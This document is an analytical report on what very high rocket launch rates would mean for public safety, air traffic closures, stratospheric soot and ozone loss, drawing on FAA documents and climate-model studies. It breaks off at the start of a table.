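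High flight rates at least produce safety evidence quickly. The FAA calculates that it takes 87,000 failure-free flights to show, with only 50% confidence, a failure rate of 8 in a million, which is typical of fatal accidents in small private planes. An industry committee advising the agency complained that this would take thousands of years at projected flight rates, but at 30 flights a day it would take about eight years. The flights count only if the vehicle stays much the same, so a company that used AI to redesign its rocket every few months might have to keep restarting the count.

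Keeping the total at its 2025 level may also be stricter than the public would demand. The FAA's accident figures imply that small planes kill or seriously injure about ten people on the ground in the US each year, including about three deaths. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety (IAASS) proposed in 2014 that the annual risk from spaceflight be a third of aviation's. A third of ten casualties would allow about 17,000 reference flights a year at today's limits, carrying 2.5 million tonnes. However, people tend to tolerate a new danger less than an old one, especially when one company causes most of it.

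The *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026) describes an FAA idea for an annual risk budget covering the whole industry, with each mission's share depending on how much it can lift. Some members liked parts of this idea, but the committee did not agree on it. It recommended that the FAA consider loosening the existing limits instead, partly because they may rule out launches from inland sites. Looser limits might do little harm at today's 200 operations a year, but they would matter far more at 20,000.

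### Coming home over land

A ship returning to Texas approaches from the west, over the Pacific, Mexico and sometimes southern California. The Part 450 limit of 0.0001 expected casualties applies to this descent. A separate rule about rare disasters requires the operator to have a way to end a failing flight safely, prove that the vehicle is about as reliable as an aircraft, or show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened.

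That last test is almost impossible to pass over land. For a casualty area of 0.01 square kilometres, it allows only one person per ten square kilometres, and even Alaska's population density is about five times that. Blowing up a failing ship would only scatter the debris, and no spacecraft has flown often enough to prove aircraft-like reliability. The committee therefore asked the FAA to exempt all returning spacecraft from the 0.001 test, leaving the ordinary limit in place.

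The committee is right that the test does not fit spacecraft, but the exemption would rely more on the operator's estimate of how likely a failure is. That estimate is least certain for a new vehicle, and the FAA had licensed only 54 re-entries by the time of the report. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003, its debris hurt nobody on the ground, but investigators calculated a 9% to 24% chance of at least one serious injury.

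Mexico has about 65 people per square kilometre, so a ship with the same casualty area breaking up over an average part of the country would cause 0.65 expected casualties. At 30 returns a day and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would be about 0.7 casualties a year. Most of the people at risk would be Mexicans, who have no vote on US launch policy.

SpaceX can reduce the danger by checking each ship before it leaves orbit and sending damaged ones to the ocean. The FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site* explains that in 2026 the agency studied larger landing areas in the Pacific and a new one in the north-east Pacific for this purpose. The checks would catch faults that appear in orbit, but not a heat shield that fails during the descent. Landing on a west coast or a platform at sea would avoid most of the flight over land, but SpaceX would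 then have to transport the ship back to its launch pad.

### Delays to air traffic

The FAA's *Final Tiered Environmental Assessment for Updates to Airspace Closures* (February 2026) estimates the effect of 25 launches and 25 returns a year in Texas. The booster lands so soon after liftoff that the airspace closure for the launch also covers the landing.

| | Launch over Florida, with booster landing | Return of the upper stage |
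|---|---|---|
| Length of closed area | 1,600 nautical miles (3,000 km) | 3,700 nautical miles (6,900 km) |
| Duration of closure | 40 minutes to 2 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Average delay to affected flights | 40 minutes, up to 2 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Flights affected each time, at busy hours | 133 to 400 | 133 to 200 |
| Flights affected a year | 2,947 to 8,860 | 2,986 to 4,490 |

The FAA's own upper total for launches is 300 higher because the agency assumes that a two-hour closure at night could affect 120 flights. The agency also gives a rate of ten aircraft an hour for that time, so the number should be 20. A launch path south of Cuba would affect more than 175 flights an hour, nearly all of them international.

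If each of the 44 launches and returns a year planned for Kennedy's pad 39A affected as many flights as in Texas, they would affect 12,000 to 26,000 flights a year. This is only a rough estimate because the routes off Florida's east coast are different.

The FAA declined to estimate the economic cost of the Texas closures, calling any figure too speculative. Roughly, a 40-minute delay costs an airline $4,000, at about $100 a minute, and costs 150 passengers another $5,000 if they value their time at $50 an hour. At $9,000 per flight, each Starship launch and return would cost airlines and passengers $2.4 million to $5.4 million, or $16 to $36 per kilogram of cargo. That is a large addition to a launch costing $67 per kilogram, but SpaceX could probably afford to compensate them. It would be harder to compensate people fairly for a greater risk of death.

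### When closures become permanent

At 30 launches a day, a rocket would lift off every 48 minutes. The shortest closure in the FAA's estimate is 40 minutes, which would leave the launch corridor open for eight minutes between launches, hardly enough time to get waiting aircraft across. If closures lasted 48 minutes or more, the corridor would never open. Of the 60 daily landings, the 30 by boosters would need no separate closure, but the 30 by upper stages would close the return corridor for at least 20 hours a day.

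Closures along a single corridor merge at the following rates:

| Closure per launch | Launches a day at which closures merge | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12 | 657,000 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 1.3 million |
| 40 minutes | 36 | 2.0 million |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 7.9 million |

Departing and returning rockets use the same airspace near the launch site, so 40-minute closures there would become continuous at only 18 flights a day, or just under a million tonnes a year. SpaceX's plan for a million tonnes could therefore close some airspace permanently if every launch were from one site. The 456 launches proposed for Texas would close airspace for far less time, between 2.3 and 5.3 hours each weekday.

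In 2022 the FAA predicted that Starship would affect air traffic much as weather does. That comparison is reasonable for 25 launches a year, but 30 flights a day would disrupt the same air routes all year, which storms don't do. Walsh reports that the agency expects at most 4,288 launches and re-entries over the next ten years. At 30 flights a day, each with a launch and a re-entry, Starship would exceed that total in about ten weeks.

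### Ways to keep the airspace open

Closures could be shortened, because most of a 40-minute closure is time for moving aircraft out of the way and back again. By 2021, the FAA had cut the average launch closure from more than four hours to just over two. SpaceX now sends live position data to the agency, which can reopen airspace within minutes of a rocket leaving it. If closures lasted ten minutes, 30 flights a day would shut each corridor for five hours in total. But debris from Flight 7 fell for about 50 minutes, so controllers would still need a way to clear the area after a failure.

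Closing airspace only after a failure would save airlines the most time. If one rocket flight in 1,000 failed, 30 a day would produce about 11 failures a year. If each failure disrupted 240 airline flights, as Flight 8 did, the total would be about 2,600 a year. Closing both corridors for 40 minutes for every rocket flight would affect about 1.5 million airline flights a year, assuming average traffic of 100 aircraft an hour in each corridor.

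Falling debris could reach airliners before they have time to leave the area. Dense pieces falling from Flight 8's altitude of about 145 km could reach them in roughly five to ten minutes. On Flight 7, the FAA took four minutes to activate the response areas, and the last aircraft needed up to 15 more minutes to leave. Live tracking would help, and Diez has said that with good enough data, controllers could treat debris almost like weather. But a ship's transmitter is likely to fail when the ship breaks up. The US Space Force, which told the FAA when Flight 8's debris was down, relied on computer models rather than tracking the pieces. Radar that followed the debris and sent warnings straight to cockpits could save several minutes.

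Airspace could stay open beneath a sufficiently reliable rocket. If 10,000 dangerous pieces fell evenly over an area the size of New Jersey, an airliner that stayed in the area while they fell would have about a 1 in 5,600 chance of being hit. Under the FAA's one-in-a-million limit, the airspace could then stay open if fewer than 1 flight in 180 failed over that area. Debris is often much denser along the middle of its path, and if it were ten times denser, the failure rate would have to be below 1 in 1,800. SpaceX could demonstrate that with about 5,400 failure-free flights, which would take six months at 30 a day.

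The limit of a one-in-a-million risk to each aircraft per launch was not designed for 10,950 launches a year. If 11 aircraft faced that risk on every launch, debris would hit one about every eight years. To reduce the rate to one hit per century, the rocket would have to be 12 times more reliable than the limit requires. Aaron Boley of the University of British Columbia told ProPublica that a 300-gram piece of debris could destroy an aircraft.

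Flight 9 showed that closing a corridor of airspace in advance prevents most emergency diversions. Airlines could also plan their schedules and fuel around a permanent corridor, as the FAA expects them to do with any predictable closure. But a permanent corridor from Texas to the Atlantic would cut across routes between the eastern US and the Caribbean, and traffic moved inland would crowd other routes. Launches to near-polar orbits would need a second corridor. Other governments would also have to agree, since the southern path could affect the airspace of Mexico, Cuba, Jamaica and the Cayman Islands.

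Launching in groups could keep the corridor open to aircraft for most of the day. If all ten Louisiana pads launched within a few minutes of each other, three groups a day could replace 30 separate closures. If each group closed the corridor for an hour, it would be shut for three hours a day instead of 20. Nobody has tried this with large rockets, and the site would need enough towers to catch ten boosters at almost the same time.

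Moving launches and landings to an empty ocean would protect people on the ground and affect far fewer flights, but it would still disrupt some. In January 2025, Qantas delayed several flights between Sydney and Johannesburg because parts of SpaceX rockets were due to fall into the southern Indian Ocean. The FAA also does not activate debris response areas in oceanic airspace that lacks radar coverage, so a spaceport in the middle of the Pacific would need either its own system for tracking debris and warning pilots or airspace closures before every flight.

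## Simulations of soot from thousands of methane rockets

Launching from empty ocean would keep rockets away from houses and most airliners, but their exhaust would still end up in the stratosphere. *Composition and Climate Impacts of increasing launches to Low Earth Orbit* (Tsigaridis, Field and colleagues, 2024) simulated 10,000 launches a year of large methane rockets. Together they lifted 800,000 tonnes a year, somewhat less than SpaceX's goal of a million. In the climate model, soot from the engines warmed parts of the stratosphere by about 5 °C and reduced the world's ozone by about 4%.

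The result depends on how much soot a methane engine makes, and nobody has published a measurement of that. Within the plausible range, soot could limit launches more tightly than fuel, launch pads or airspace do, or it could have almost no effect on them.

### How a rocket engine makes soot

Methane that burns completely becomes carbon dioxide and water, leaving no soot. Rocket engines burn it incompletely because engineers supply more fuel than the oxygen can burn. The extra fuel keeps the engine cooler and makes the exhaust molecules lighter, so they leave the nozzle faster. Some engines also run a film of unburned fuel along the chamber walls to cool them. Fischer, Fasoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Launch Emission Assessment Tool (LEAT v1.0)*, explain that the propellants mix unevenly, so soot can form in the cooling film and wherever else oxygen runs short. Heat breaks the fuel molecules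 apart there, and the fragments join into solid particles about 40 nanometres across, roughly a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair.

The amount of soot an engine emits also depends on how it drives its pumps. In an open-cycle engine, such as the Merlin on Falcon 9, a small separate burner powers the pumps. It burns a very fuel-rich mixture and vents its exhaust overboard. Fischer and colleagues calculated that soot makes up 1.8% of Merlin's exhaust by mass, all of it from this burner. Starship's Raptor is a closed-cycle engine, which sends the gas that drove its pumps into the main chamber to burn again.

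At low altitude, most of the soot burns up in the hot plume as it mixes with air. Higher up there is less oxygen, and the plume spreads out and cools faster. Fischer and colleagues estimate the share of soot that survives at an altitude of h kilometres as:

surviving share = 0.04 × e^(0.12 × (h − 15))

They hold the share at 4% below 15 km and cap it at 100%. By this formula, 24% of the soot survives at 30 km and all of it survives above about 42 km. Barker, Marais and McDowell (2024), in *Global 3D rocket launch and re-entry air pollutant and CO2 emissions*, used the same relationship in their inventory of rocket pollution. They warn that it rests on only four data points, all from kerosene rockets and none from above 40 km.

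Rockets burn much of their propellant at altitudes where soot persists. *Space Sustainability* (2026) cites an estimate that a typical rocket burns two thirds of its propellant above the tropopause, the boundary between the troposphere and the stratosphere.

### The Goddard simulations

Tsigaridis and colleagues used ModelE, the climate model of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. It divides the atmosphere into cells 2° of latitude by 2.5° of longitude, up to a height of about 65 km, and calculates the chemistry, particles, radiation and winds in each. The researchers set greenhouse gases and ocean temperatures to the levels expected in 2050 under an intermediate emissions scenario. Each simulation repeated the year 2050 sixty times, and they discarded the first ten years because the model was still settling.

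One of the 21 simulations had no rockets. The other 20 covered every combination of two launch sites (Cape Canaveral in Florida and Māhia in New Zealand), two launch rates (1,000 and 10,000 a year) and five choices of exhaust: soot, carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides or water vapour alone, or all four together. Every launch carried 80 tonnes to low Earth orbit.

The gases had little effect. At 10,000 launches a year, rockets emitted 140,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, compared with 2 million from aircraft and 8.3 million from lightning. The amount in the stratosphere hardly changed. Above the launch site, carbon monoxide at the top of the model increased more than sixfold, but worldwide it increased by only 12% at that height, because it breaks down before it can spread far. The rockets' own water vapour added about 2% to the water in the stratosphere.

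Soot had a much larger effect because the stratosphere normally contains so little of it. Ten thousand launches emitted 84,000 tonnes a year, or 1.3% of the world total, most of which comes from fires and from human activity on the ground. Yet the soot in the whole atmosphere increased from 92,000 to 298,000 tonnes, so more than two thirds of it came from rockets. (The paper gives the total with rockets as 298 million tonnes, but this must be a misprint, since it also describes the increase as threefold.)

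Without rockets, soot in the model stays in the air for an average of 5.3 days. Rocket soot stays for an average of 2.5 years, about 170 times as long, calculated by dividing the 206,000 tonnes of extra soot in the air by the 84,000 tonnes the rockets emit each year.

| | 1,000 launches a year | 10,000 launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mass lifted, tonnes a year | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| Soot emitted by rockets, tonnes a year | 8,400 | 84,000 |
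| Soot in the atmosphere, tonnes (92,000 without rockets) | 110,000 | 298,000 |
| Greatest warming in the stratosphere | About 1 °C | About 5 °C |
| Warming at the tropopause | About 0.3 °C | More than 1.5 °C |
| Extra water in the stratosphere when rockets emit soot | 7% | 50% |
| Ozone loss from soot alone | 2 Dobson units (0.6%) | 13 Dobson units (4.2%) |

Launching from New Zealand instead of Florida put most of the soot in the southern hemisphere but otherwise made little difference to its distribution. Moving a launch site could therefore change which hemisphere received more of the soot, but it wouldn't reduce the total.

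### From warm air to thinner ozone

Some of the warming from soot occurs near the tropopause, the lower boundary of the stratosphere. Most air enters the stratosphere over the tropics, where the tropopause is normally so cold, about −80 °C, that nearly all the water in the rising air freezes out, which keeps the stratosphere dry.

A warmer boundary lets more water through. At that temperature, each extra degree allows air to hold about 16% more vapour, so 0.3 °C of warming should let in about 5% more water and 1.5 °C about 27% more. The model produced larger increases, of 7% and 50%. But the paper gives an increase of at most 12% where it describes how the water varies with height, and it doesn't explain the difference. The finding that soot makes the stratosphere wetter is therefore more reliable than the estimates of how much.

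Both the heat and the water affect ozone. Ultraviolet light splits oxygen molecules into single atoms. An atom can join an oxygen molecule to make ozone, or it can meet an ozone molecule and turn it back into ordinary oxygen:

O + O₂ → O₃

O + O₃ → 2O₂

Warming slows the first reaction and speeds up the second. At −23 °C, a typical temperature in the upper stratosphere, 5 °C of warming makes the second reaction about 18% faster. The extra water also produces more hydroxyl (OH), a fragment of the water molecule that can destroy ozone without being used up.

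In the Goddard simulations, soot from 10,000 launches removed 13 of the 313 Dobson units in the average ozone column, or 4.2%. *Radiative Forcing and Ozone Depletion of a Decade of Satellite Megaconstellation Missions* (Barker, Rollins and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half as much loss, 2%, to regulated sources such as the old refrigerant gases. As a rule of thumb, losing 1% of the ozone lets through about 1.2% more of the ultraviolet that causes sunburn, so a 4.2% loss would let through about 5% more.

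In the lower stratosphere, ozone decreased near the poles and increased over the tropics. Part of the tropical increase probably comes from ozone losses higher up, which let more ultraviolet light through to make ozone below. In the upper stratosphere, 1,000 launches reduced ozone at middle latitudes but 10,000 launches increased it. Tsigaridis and colleagues say they need to study the winds further to explain why.

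They also argue that the warming is too slight to change reaction rates much, so the chemical changes must come mainly from the extra hydroxyl. This is true of the reaction they give figures for, between hydroxyl and carbon monoxide, which speeds up by 1% or less. But the reaction between oxygen atoms and ozone is far more sensitive to temperature, so direct heating may affect ozone more than they suggest.

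The soot also changed the Earth's energy balance. Fewer high clouds formed in the warmer air near the tropopause, so the planet reflected less sunlight. The change in reflection was statistically significant only near the poles. The paper gives no overall radiative forcing in watts per square metre. Its simulations hold ocean temperatures fixed, so they can't show how much the Earth's surface would warm or cool.

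### What studies of kerosene rockets add

In 2022 NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, published simulations of soot from kerosene rockets. Its scientists used a different climate model and added 10,000, 30,000 or 100,000 tonnes of soot a year at a single location, at about the latitude of Florida. Because they chose the amounts of soot directly, their results should apply fairly well to methane rockets that emit the same amount.

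Average ozone fell by 3.5 Dobson units at the lowest emission rate, 9 at the middle rate and 20 at the highest. By interpolation, 84,000 tonnes of soot would remove about 18 units in the NOAA model, compared with 13 in the Goddard model. Soot stays in the stratosphere slightly longer in the NOAA model, about three years, which may explain some of the difference. The agreement is encouraging, but the studies aren't fully independent because they share two authors, and Martin Ross of the Aerospace Corporation, who co-wrote the 2022 study, supplied the emission profiles for the Goddard simulations.

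Changes in the north were larger than the global averages. With 10,000 tonnes of soot a year, the stratosphere over the North Pole warmed by 1.5 °C and lost 16 Dobson units of ozone in June. In the northern hemisphere, the circulation that carries stratospheric air from the tropics towards the poles slowed by 10–20% for much of the year. Over the South Pole, the springtime ozone hole deepened by 6 Dobson units, even though all the soot came from the northern hemisphere.

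Heat seems to cause most of this loss. Soot particles also pick up a coating of sulphate, which gives ozone-destroying reactions more surface. The NOAA team repeated the 10,000-tonne simulation without that extra surface and found a similar pattern and amount of ozone loss, so the Goddard study's omission of reactions on soot probably makes little difference to its results.

The Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 put about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the lower stratosphere. The 84,000 tonnes a year in the Goddard study is about four times that amount, though rockets release soot throughout the stratosphere.

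*Soot from rocket launches is polluting Earth's upper atmosphere* (Dumé, 2026) describes a more recent study based on real launches. Connor Barker and colleagues at University College London used launches and re-entries from 2020 to 2022 to project future growth. They expect rockets to emit about 870 tonnes of soot a year by 2029, more than all the passenger cars in the UK. They also found that a tonne of rocket soot affects the climate 540 times as strongly as a tonne from sources on the ground. Barker thinks the emissions forecast is probably too low because the number of launches has grown so quickly since 2022.

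Barker told Dumé that this pollution resembles "an unregulated geoengineering experiment", because the soot slightly cools the ground. In figures that Barker and colleagues presented in 2025, the planet at first gains 6.47 milliwatts per square metre, because soot absorbs sunlight that would otherwise have gone back to space. The stratosphere then warms and radiates more heat away. After this adjustment, the forcing is −6.40 milliwatts per square metre, because the soot also blocks sunlight that would have warmed the air and ground below.

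If the forcing grew in proportion to the soot, 84,000 tonnes a year would produce about −0.6 watts per square metre, enough to offset more than a quarter of the warming effect of the carbon dioxide people have added. The real cooling might be weaker, since 100,000 tonnes a year cooled the Earth's surface by only about 0.2 °C in the NOAA model. Soot would also be a poor way to cool the planet because it damages the ozone layer.

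Both effects would fade quickly if launches stopped. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, about 14% of the soot would remain after five years. The effects of soot are therefore easier to reverse than those of carbon dioxide, and regulators could undo a mistake within a decade. But if a society had come to rely on the cooling, the warming that the soot had masked would return just as fast.

### An emission index nobody has measured

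Tsigaridis and colleagues assumed that a methane engine emits 7.5 grams of soot per kilogram of propellant at high altitude. They got this number by dividing the usual figure for kerosene, 30 grams, by four. They acknowledge large uncertainties and say that nobody had published a measurement of soot at the nozzle of a methane engine.

Other researchers use a similar value. Barker, Marais and McDowell assume 5 grams for methane and 22 for kerosene, while Fischer and colleagues use 5 and 25. Both teams take the methane figure from *Commercial Space Vehicle Emissions Modeling*, a 2021 report, so their agreement is not independent support. According to Fischer and colleagues, the report's values for fuels other than kerosene come from assumptions or earlier literature.

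At the other extreme, FAA's *Exhaust Plume Calculations for SpaceX Raptor Booster Engine* predicts no soot from the engine that powers Starship. That could be nearly right, because a closed-cycle engine doesn't vent sooty pump exhaust. But the prediction is a calculation for sea level, and calculations can easily miss soot because it forms where the fuel and oxygen mix badly. Fischer and colleagues also found no soot in Merlin's main chamber when they assumed perfect mixing, even though Merlin burns kerosene.

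A June 2026 preprint by Fischer and colleagues lists soot measurements for only a few rockets and engines, including the Athena II rocket, the F-1 engines of the Saturn V and the Space Shuttle's solid boosters, and none of them burns methane. In February 2023 a NASA aircraft sampled the plume of a kerosene rocket just above the tropopause, but nobody has published measurements from a similar flight through a methane rocket's plume.

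Lober, Knapp and Hardi (2026), in *Towards Determining OH*, CH* and C2* Concentrations in LOX/Methane Rocket Engine Tests*, recorded the light from methane engine exhaust at a German test site. They looked for the glow of C₂, a two-carbon molecule that can indicate soot formation. Their method doesn't yet give an emission index, and they describe it as a first step.

Even a flight through Starship's plume might not show how much soot the rocket emits at higher altitudes. Research aircraft can reach about 20 km, where only 7% of the soot survives, according to Fischer's formula. A plume that looked clean there could still contain 14 times as much soot above 42 km. Scientists would also need samples from close to the nozzle on a test stand, or from a balloon or small rocket high in the stratosphere. That would be difficult but would cost very little compared with a $100 billion spaceport.

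### Cleaner fuel in bigger rockets

The Space Review's *Space launch and reentry environmental concerns are real, but can be mitigated* argues that reusable methane rockets will remove much of the problem. It compares predictions of rocket pollution to Victorian fears that horse manure would bury cities, which became irrelevant when cars replaced horses. Laboratory studies show that methane forms much less soot than kerosene. The article also points out that methane leaves almost no carbon inside engines, but those deposits form in the cooling channels, where hot metal heats the fuel before it burns, so they are weak evidence about soot in the exhaust.

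The main difficulty is that the new rockets are much bigger. One Starship launch burns about ten times as much propellant as a Falcon 9 launch, according to Fischer and colleagues. Their emission indices and flight profiles imply that a Falcon 9 leaves about 4.6 tonnes of soot above 15 km, ignoring any soot that burns off above the tropopause. A reference flight leaves about 7.7 tonnes above 19.5 km. A methane rocket could therefore emit more soot per launch than the kerosene rocket it replaces, even if its fuel produces only a fifth as much soot per kilogram.

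Methane compares better when soot is measured per tonne of cargo. A Falcon 9 carrying 17 tonnes of satellites emits about 270 kg of soot per tonne, while the reference flight emits 51 kg. This fivefold reduction would greatly cut pollution if the world launched no more than it does now. But at 51 kg per tonne, SpaceX's plan would produce about 51,000 tonnes of soot a year, compared with roughly 1,000 tonnes from all rockets today.

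According to The Space Review, nitrogen oxides from re-entry would be a bigger atmospheric problem than soot, and the main one, at 10,000 Starship flights a year. That depends partly on how much soot methane engines emit, which has not been measured.

### Soot per tonne lifted

The amount of soot that each tonne of cargo leaves in the upper atmosphere is:

soot per tonne lifted = emission index × propellant burned at high altitude / cargo

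Fischer and colleagues calculate that Starship burns a third of its propellant by an altitude of 19.5 km and 64% by 100 km, so the reference flight burns about 1,540 tonnes between those altitudes. The table multiplies that amount by several emission indices. Its last column shows how much mass rockets could lift each year before soot reduced the world's ozone by 1%. That loss takes about 16,000 tonnes of soot a year, based on interpolation between the two Goddard results.

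| Emission index, grams per kilogram | Where the value comes from | Soot per flight, tonnes | Soot per tonne lifted, kg | Soot from lifting a million tonnes, tonnes | Mass lifted for a 1% ozone loss, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Common assumption for kerosene | 46 | 308 | 308,000 | 52,000 |
| 7.5 | Tsigaridis and colleagues, for methane | 11.6 | 77 | 77,000 | 210,000 |
| 5 | Barker and colleagues, for methane | 7.7 | 51 | 51,000 | 310,000 |
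| 1 | Illustration | 1.5 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.6 million |
| 0.1 | Illustration | 0.15 | 1 | 1,000 | 16 million |
| 0 | FAA calculation for Raptor | 0 | 0 | 0 | No limit from soot |

With the Goddard index, SpaceX's plan for a million tonnes a year would emit 77,000 tonnes of soot, almost as much as the larger Goddard scenario. The expected ozone loss would be about 12 Dobson units, or nearly 4%. To keep the loss to 1%, the engines would have to emit less than about 1.6 grams of soot per kilogram. At 100,000 flights a year, which would lift 15 million tonnes, the limit would be about 0.1 grams per kilogram.

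The table follows the Goddard study in assuming that all soot survives above the tropopause. Under Fischer's formula, some of it burns up at altitudes as high as 42 km, which would cut the amount of soot by about a third. But the NOAA results imply that about 8,000 tonnes of soot a year would be enough for a 1% ozone loss, which would halve every tonnage in the last column.

The table also leaves out the 36% of propellant that Starship burns above 100 km. That exhaust is too slow to stay in orbit, so some of its soot should eventually sink into the stratosphere. If all of it did, the totals would more than double.

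Engineers may be able to make the engines cleaner. Better mixing and less fuel in the cooling film should both reduce soot, though using less fuel in the film would expose the chamber walls to more heat. Jet engines show how far combustion can improve. Ross told The Space Review that a sooty kerosene rocket engine emits about a thousand times as much soot per kilogram of fuel as a jet engine at cruising height. If a methane rocket were as clean as that jet engine, emitting about 0.03 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, rockets could lift roughly 50 million tonnes a year before their soot reduced global ozone by 1%.

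## The Skylon simulation: water vapour and nitrogen oxides from 100,000 flights a year

Rockets that made no soot would still put water vapour into the stratosphere, and everything returning from orbit would still heat the air enough to form nitrogen oxides. In *Global atmospheric response to emissions from a proposed reusable space launch system*, Larson, Portmann and colleagues (2017) simulated both effects at up to a million flights a year. They chose Skylon, a proposed British spaceplane that burns hydrogen, which contains no carbon and so can't form soot.

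In Larson and colleagues' simulation, 100,000 Skylon flights a year, enough to lift about 1.5 million tonnes, thinned the ozone layer by 0.5%. In the Goddard simulations, soot caused about eight times as much ozone loss at roughly half the tonnage. However, a 2026 study implies that nitrogen oxides from re-entry destroy far more ozone per tonne than Larson and colleagues found.

### A spaceplane to build power stations in orbit

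Skylon would have taken off from a runway and reached orbit without dropping any stages. Its engines would have burned hydrogen, using oxygen from the air as a jet does up to an altitude of 28.5 km, then liquid oxygen carried on board up to about 80 km. Reaction Engines, the company developing it, collapsed in 2024 without building one.

*SKYLON Spaceplane* gives a payload of 15 tonnes to low Earth orbit for the later D-1 design. An earlier design in *The SKYLON Spaceplane* had a payload of 12 tonnes, and using that figure would reduce the tonnages below by a fifth.

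The launch rates came from a proposal to build 3,000 one-gigawatt solar power stations in orbit and beam their electricity to the ground. It called for at least 10,000 flights a year for ten years. At 15 tonnes per flight, 10,000 flights a year would allow only 0.5 kg of station per kilowatt, a twentieth of SpaceX's already ambitious target for computing satellites. Larson and colleagues' main scenario of 100,000 flights a year would allow a more believable 5 kg per kilowatt.

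### Water in very dry air

Each Skylon flight would emit about 600 tonnes of water, more than twice the 275 tonnes that the earlier design weighed at take-off. This is possible because eight ninths of water's mass is oxygen, and Skylon would take much of its oxygen from the air. About 400 of the 600 tonnes would enter the atmosphere above 17 km.

The stratosphere holds about 1.5 billion tonnes of water. At 100,000 flights a year, Skylon would add 40 million tonnes annually, just under 3% of that total. Larson and colleagues assumed that the water stays for about three years, which suggests a lasting increase of 8–9%. In their climate model, stratospheric water increased by 10%, and water in the mesosphere, where the air is far thinner, roughly doubled.

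The extra water has three main effects. Sunlight and chemical reactions turn some of it into hydroxyl, which destroys ozone. Water vapour also radiates heat to space, which cooled the simulated stratosphere by up to 1 °C below 45 km and by 1–3 °C above. Cooling slows the reaction between oxygen atoms and ozone, so it protects some of the ozone that hydroxyl would otherwise destroy. (Soot does the opposite, because it warms the stratosphere.)

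Colder, wetter air forms more ice cloud. In the simulation, 100,000 flights a year increased cloud cover by roughly 20% about 80 km above both poles and about 20 km above Antarctica. The higher clouds are mainly a visual effect, a silvery glow seen from the ground after sunset. The lower clouds do more harm, because reactions on their surfaces turn chlorine from old refrigerants into forms that attack ozone. However, they contributed little to the simulated global ozone loss, and should matter less as the chlorine declines.

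### Nitrogen oxides from a shock wave

A returning spacecraft compresses the air in front of it into a shock wave. Above about 1,800 kelvin (1,500 °C), nitrogen and oxygen molecules in the air break apart and recombine as nitric oxide:

N₂ + O → NO + N

N + O₂ → NO + O

The amount of nitric oxide formed rises exponentially with temperature, and some of it survives as the air cools. Its nitrogen and oxygen both come from the air, so even a spacecraft that returns undamaged produces nitric oxide.

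Researchers usually estimate the nitrogen oxides produced by a returning spacecraft as a percentage of its mass. In 1976 the NASA scientist Chul Park calculated 4.5–9% for the Space Shuttle, and in 1980 he and a colleague raised this to 17.5%, give or take 5.3 percentage points. Larson and colleagues applied the later figure to Skylon and got 9.9 tonnes per return, which implies a returning mass of about 56 tonnes. They estimated another 1.4 tonnes from the jet phase of the climb and assumed none from the rocket phase.

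The 17.5% figure is plausible on energy grounds. At 7.8 km per second, each kilogram of spacecraft has 30 megajoules of kinetic energy, and making 0.175 kg of nitric oxide takes about 0.5 megajoules, less than 2% of that. But emissions depend on speed, path and surface area as well as mass, as Ryan, Marais and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions*. They still used 17.5% for Blue Origin's tourist capsule, which returns at only about 1 km per second. Making that much nitric oxide would take nearly all the capsule's kinetic energy at that speed, so the rule must greatly overestimate emissions from slow vehicles.

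Nitrogen oxides are harmful in small amounts because they destroy ozone without being used up:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The first reaction uses up nitric oxide and the second regenerates it, which allows it to destroy another ozone molecule. The cycle continues until the nitrogen turns into a less reactive compound or leaves the stratosphere.

### Results from 10,000 to a million flights

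Larson and colleagues used two models. WACCM is a three-dimensional climate model that reaches an altitude of 140 km and calculates weather and chemistry together. They simulated 60 years per scenario with it, placing emissions at the equator and holding greenhouse gases and chlorine at year-2000 levels. NOCAR is a simpler model that represents only latitude and height, so it is fast enough for many extra tests.

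The table converts their flight rates to tonnes at 15 tonnes per flight. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 95% level, meaning WACCM's natural year-to-year variation would rarely produce so large a change. The researchers did not calculate significance for NOCAR.

| Flights a year | Mass lifted, tonnes a year | Ozone change in WACCM, Dobson units | Ozone change in NOCAR, Dobson units | Radiative forcing in WACCM, watts per square metre |
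|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 150,000 | Not run with final emissions | −0.2 | Not run with final emissions |
| 100,000 | 1.5 million | −1.4* | −1.5 | −0.01 |
| 300,000 | 4.5 million | −3.5* | −3.9 | 0.09* |
| 1,000,000 | 15 million | −11.0* | Not run | 0.28* |

A preliminary WACCM run at 10,000 flights a year, with a different emissions profile, showed no significant global changes. At higher rates, ozone loss grew almost in proportion to the number of flights. Interpolation gives a 1% loss, or about 3 Dobson units, at roughly 250,000 flights a year, which would lift 3.8 million tonnes.

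The climate effect is less certain at the main scenario's rate. The paper's summary gives a forcing of about 0.03 watts per square metre for 100,000 flights, but the researchers got this figure by scaling down the results for higher rates. Their simulation of 100,000 flights gave −0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At a million flights, the forcing is clear at 0.28, about an eighth of the forcing from the carbon dioxide people have added to the atmosphere.

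Ozone fell at all latitudes above about 25 km but increased between 18 and 24 km. The increase occurred partly because more ultraviolet light reached that layer and made new ozone, and partly because nitrogen oxides from the jet phase produce ozone at low altitudes, as they do in city smog. Polar losses exceeded 2% and were greatest in the Antarctic spring. The Arctic lost no ozone on average at 100,000 flights a year but lost 7 Dobson units at 300,000, probably because the stratosphere had cooled enough to change the balance of reactions. Scaling ozone loss in proportion to the number of flights may therefore miss sharper regional changes.

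The global average ozone loss hardly depended on when or where the flights took place. In NOCAR, using the chlorine and greenhouse gas levels projected for 2100 changed the loss by 6% or less, and moving the launch site away from the tropics left it about the same.

### Where the two models disagreed

WACCM and NOCAR agreed closely on total ozone loss but not on its causes. Larson and colleagues simulated 100,000 flights with different combinations of pollutants:

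| Emissions included | Ozone change in WACCM, Dobson units | Ozone change in NOCAR, Dobson units |
|---|---|---|
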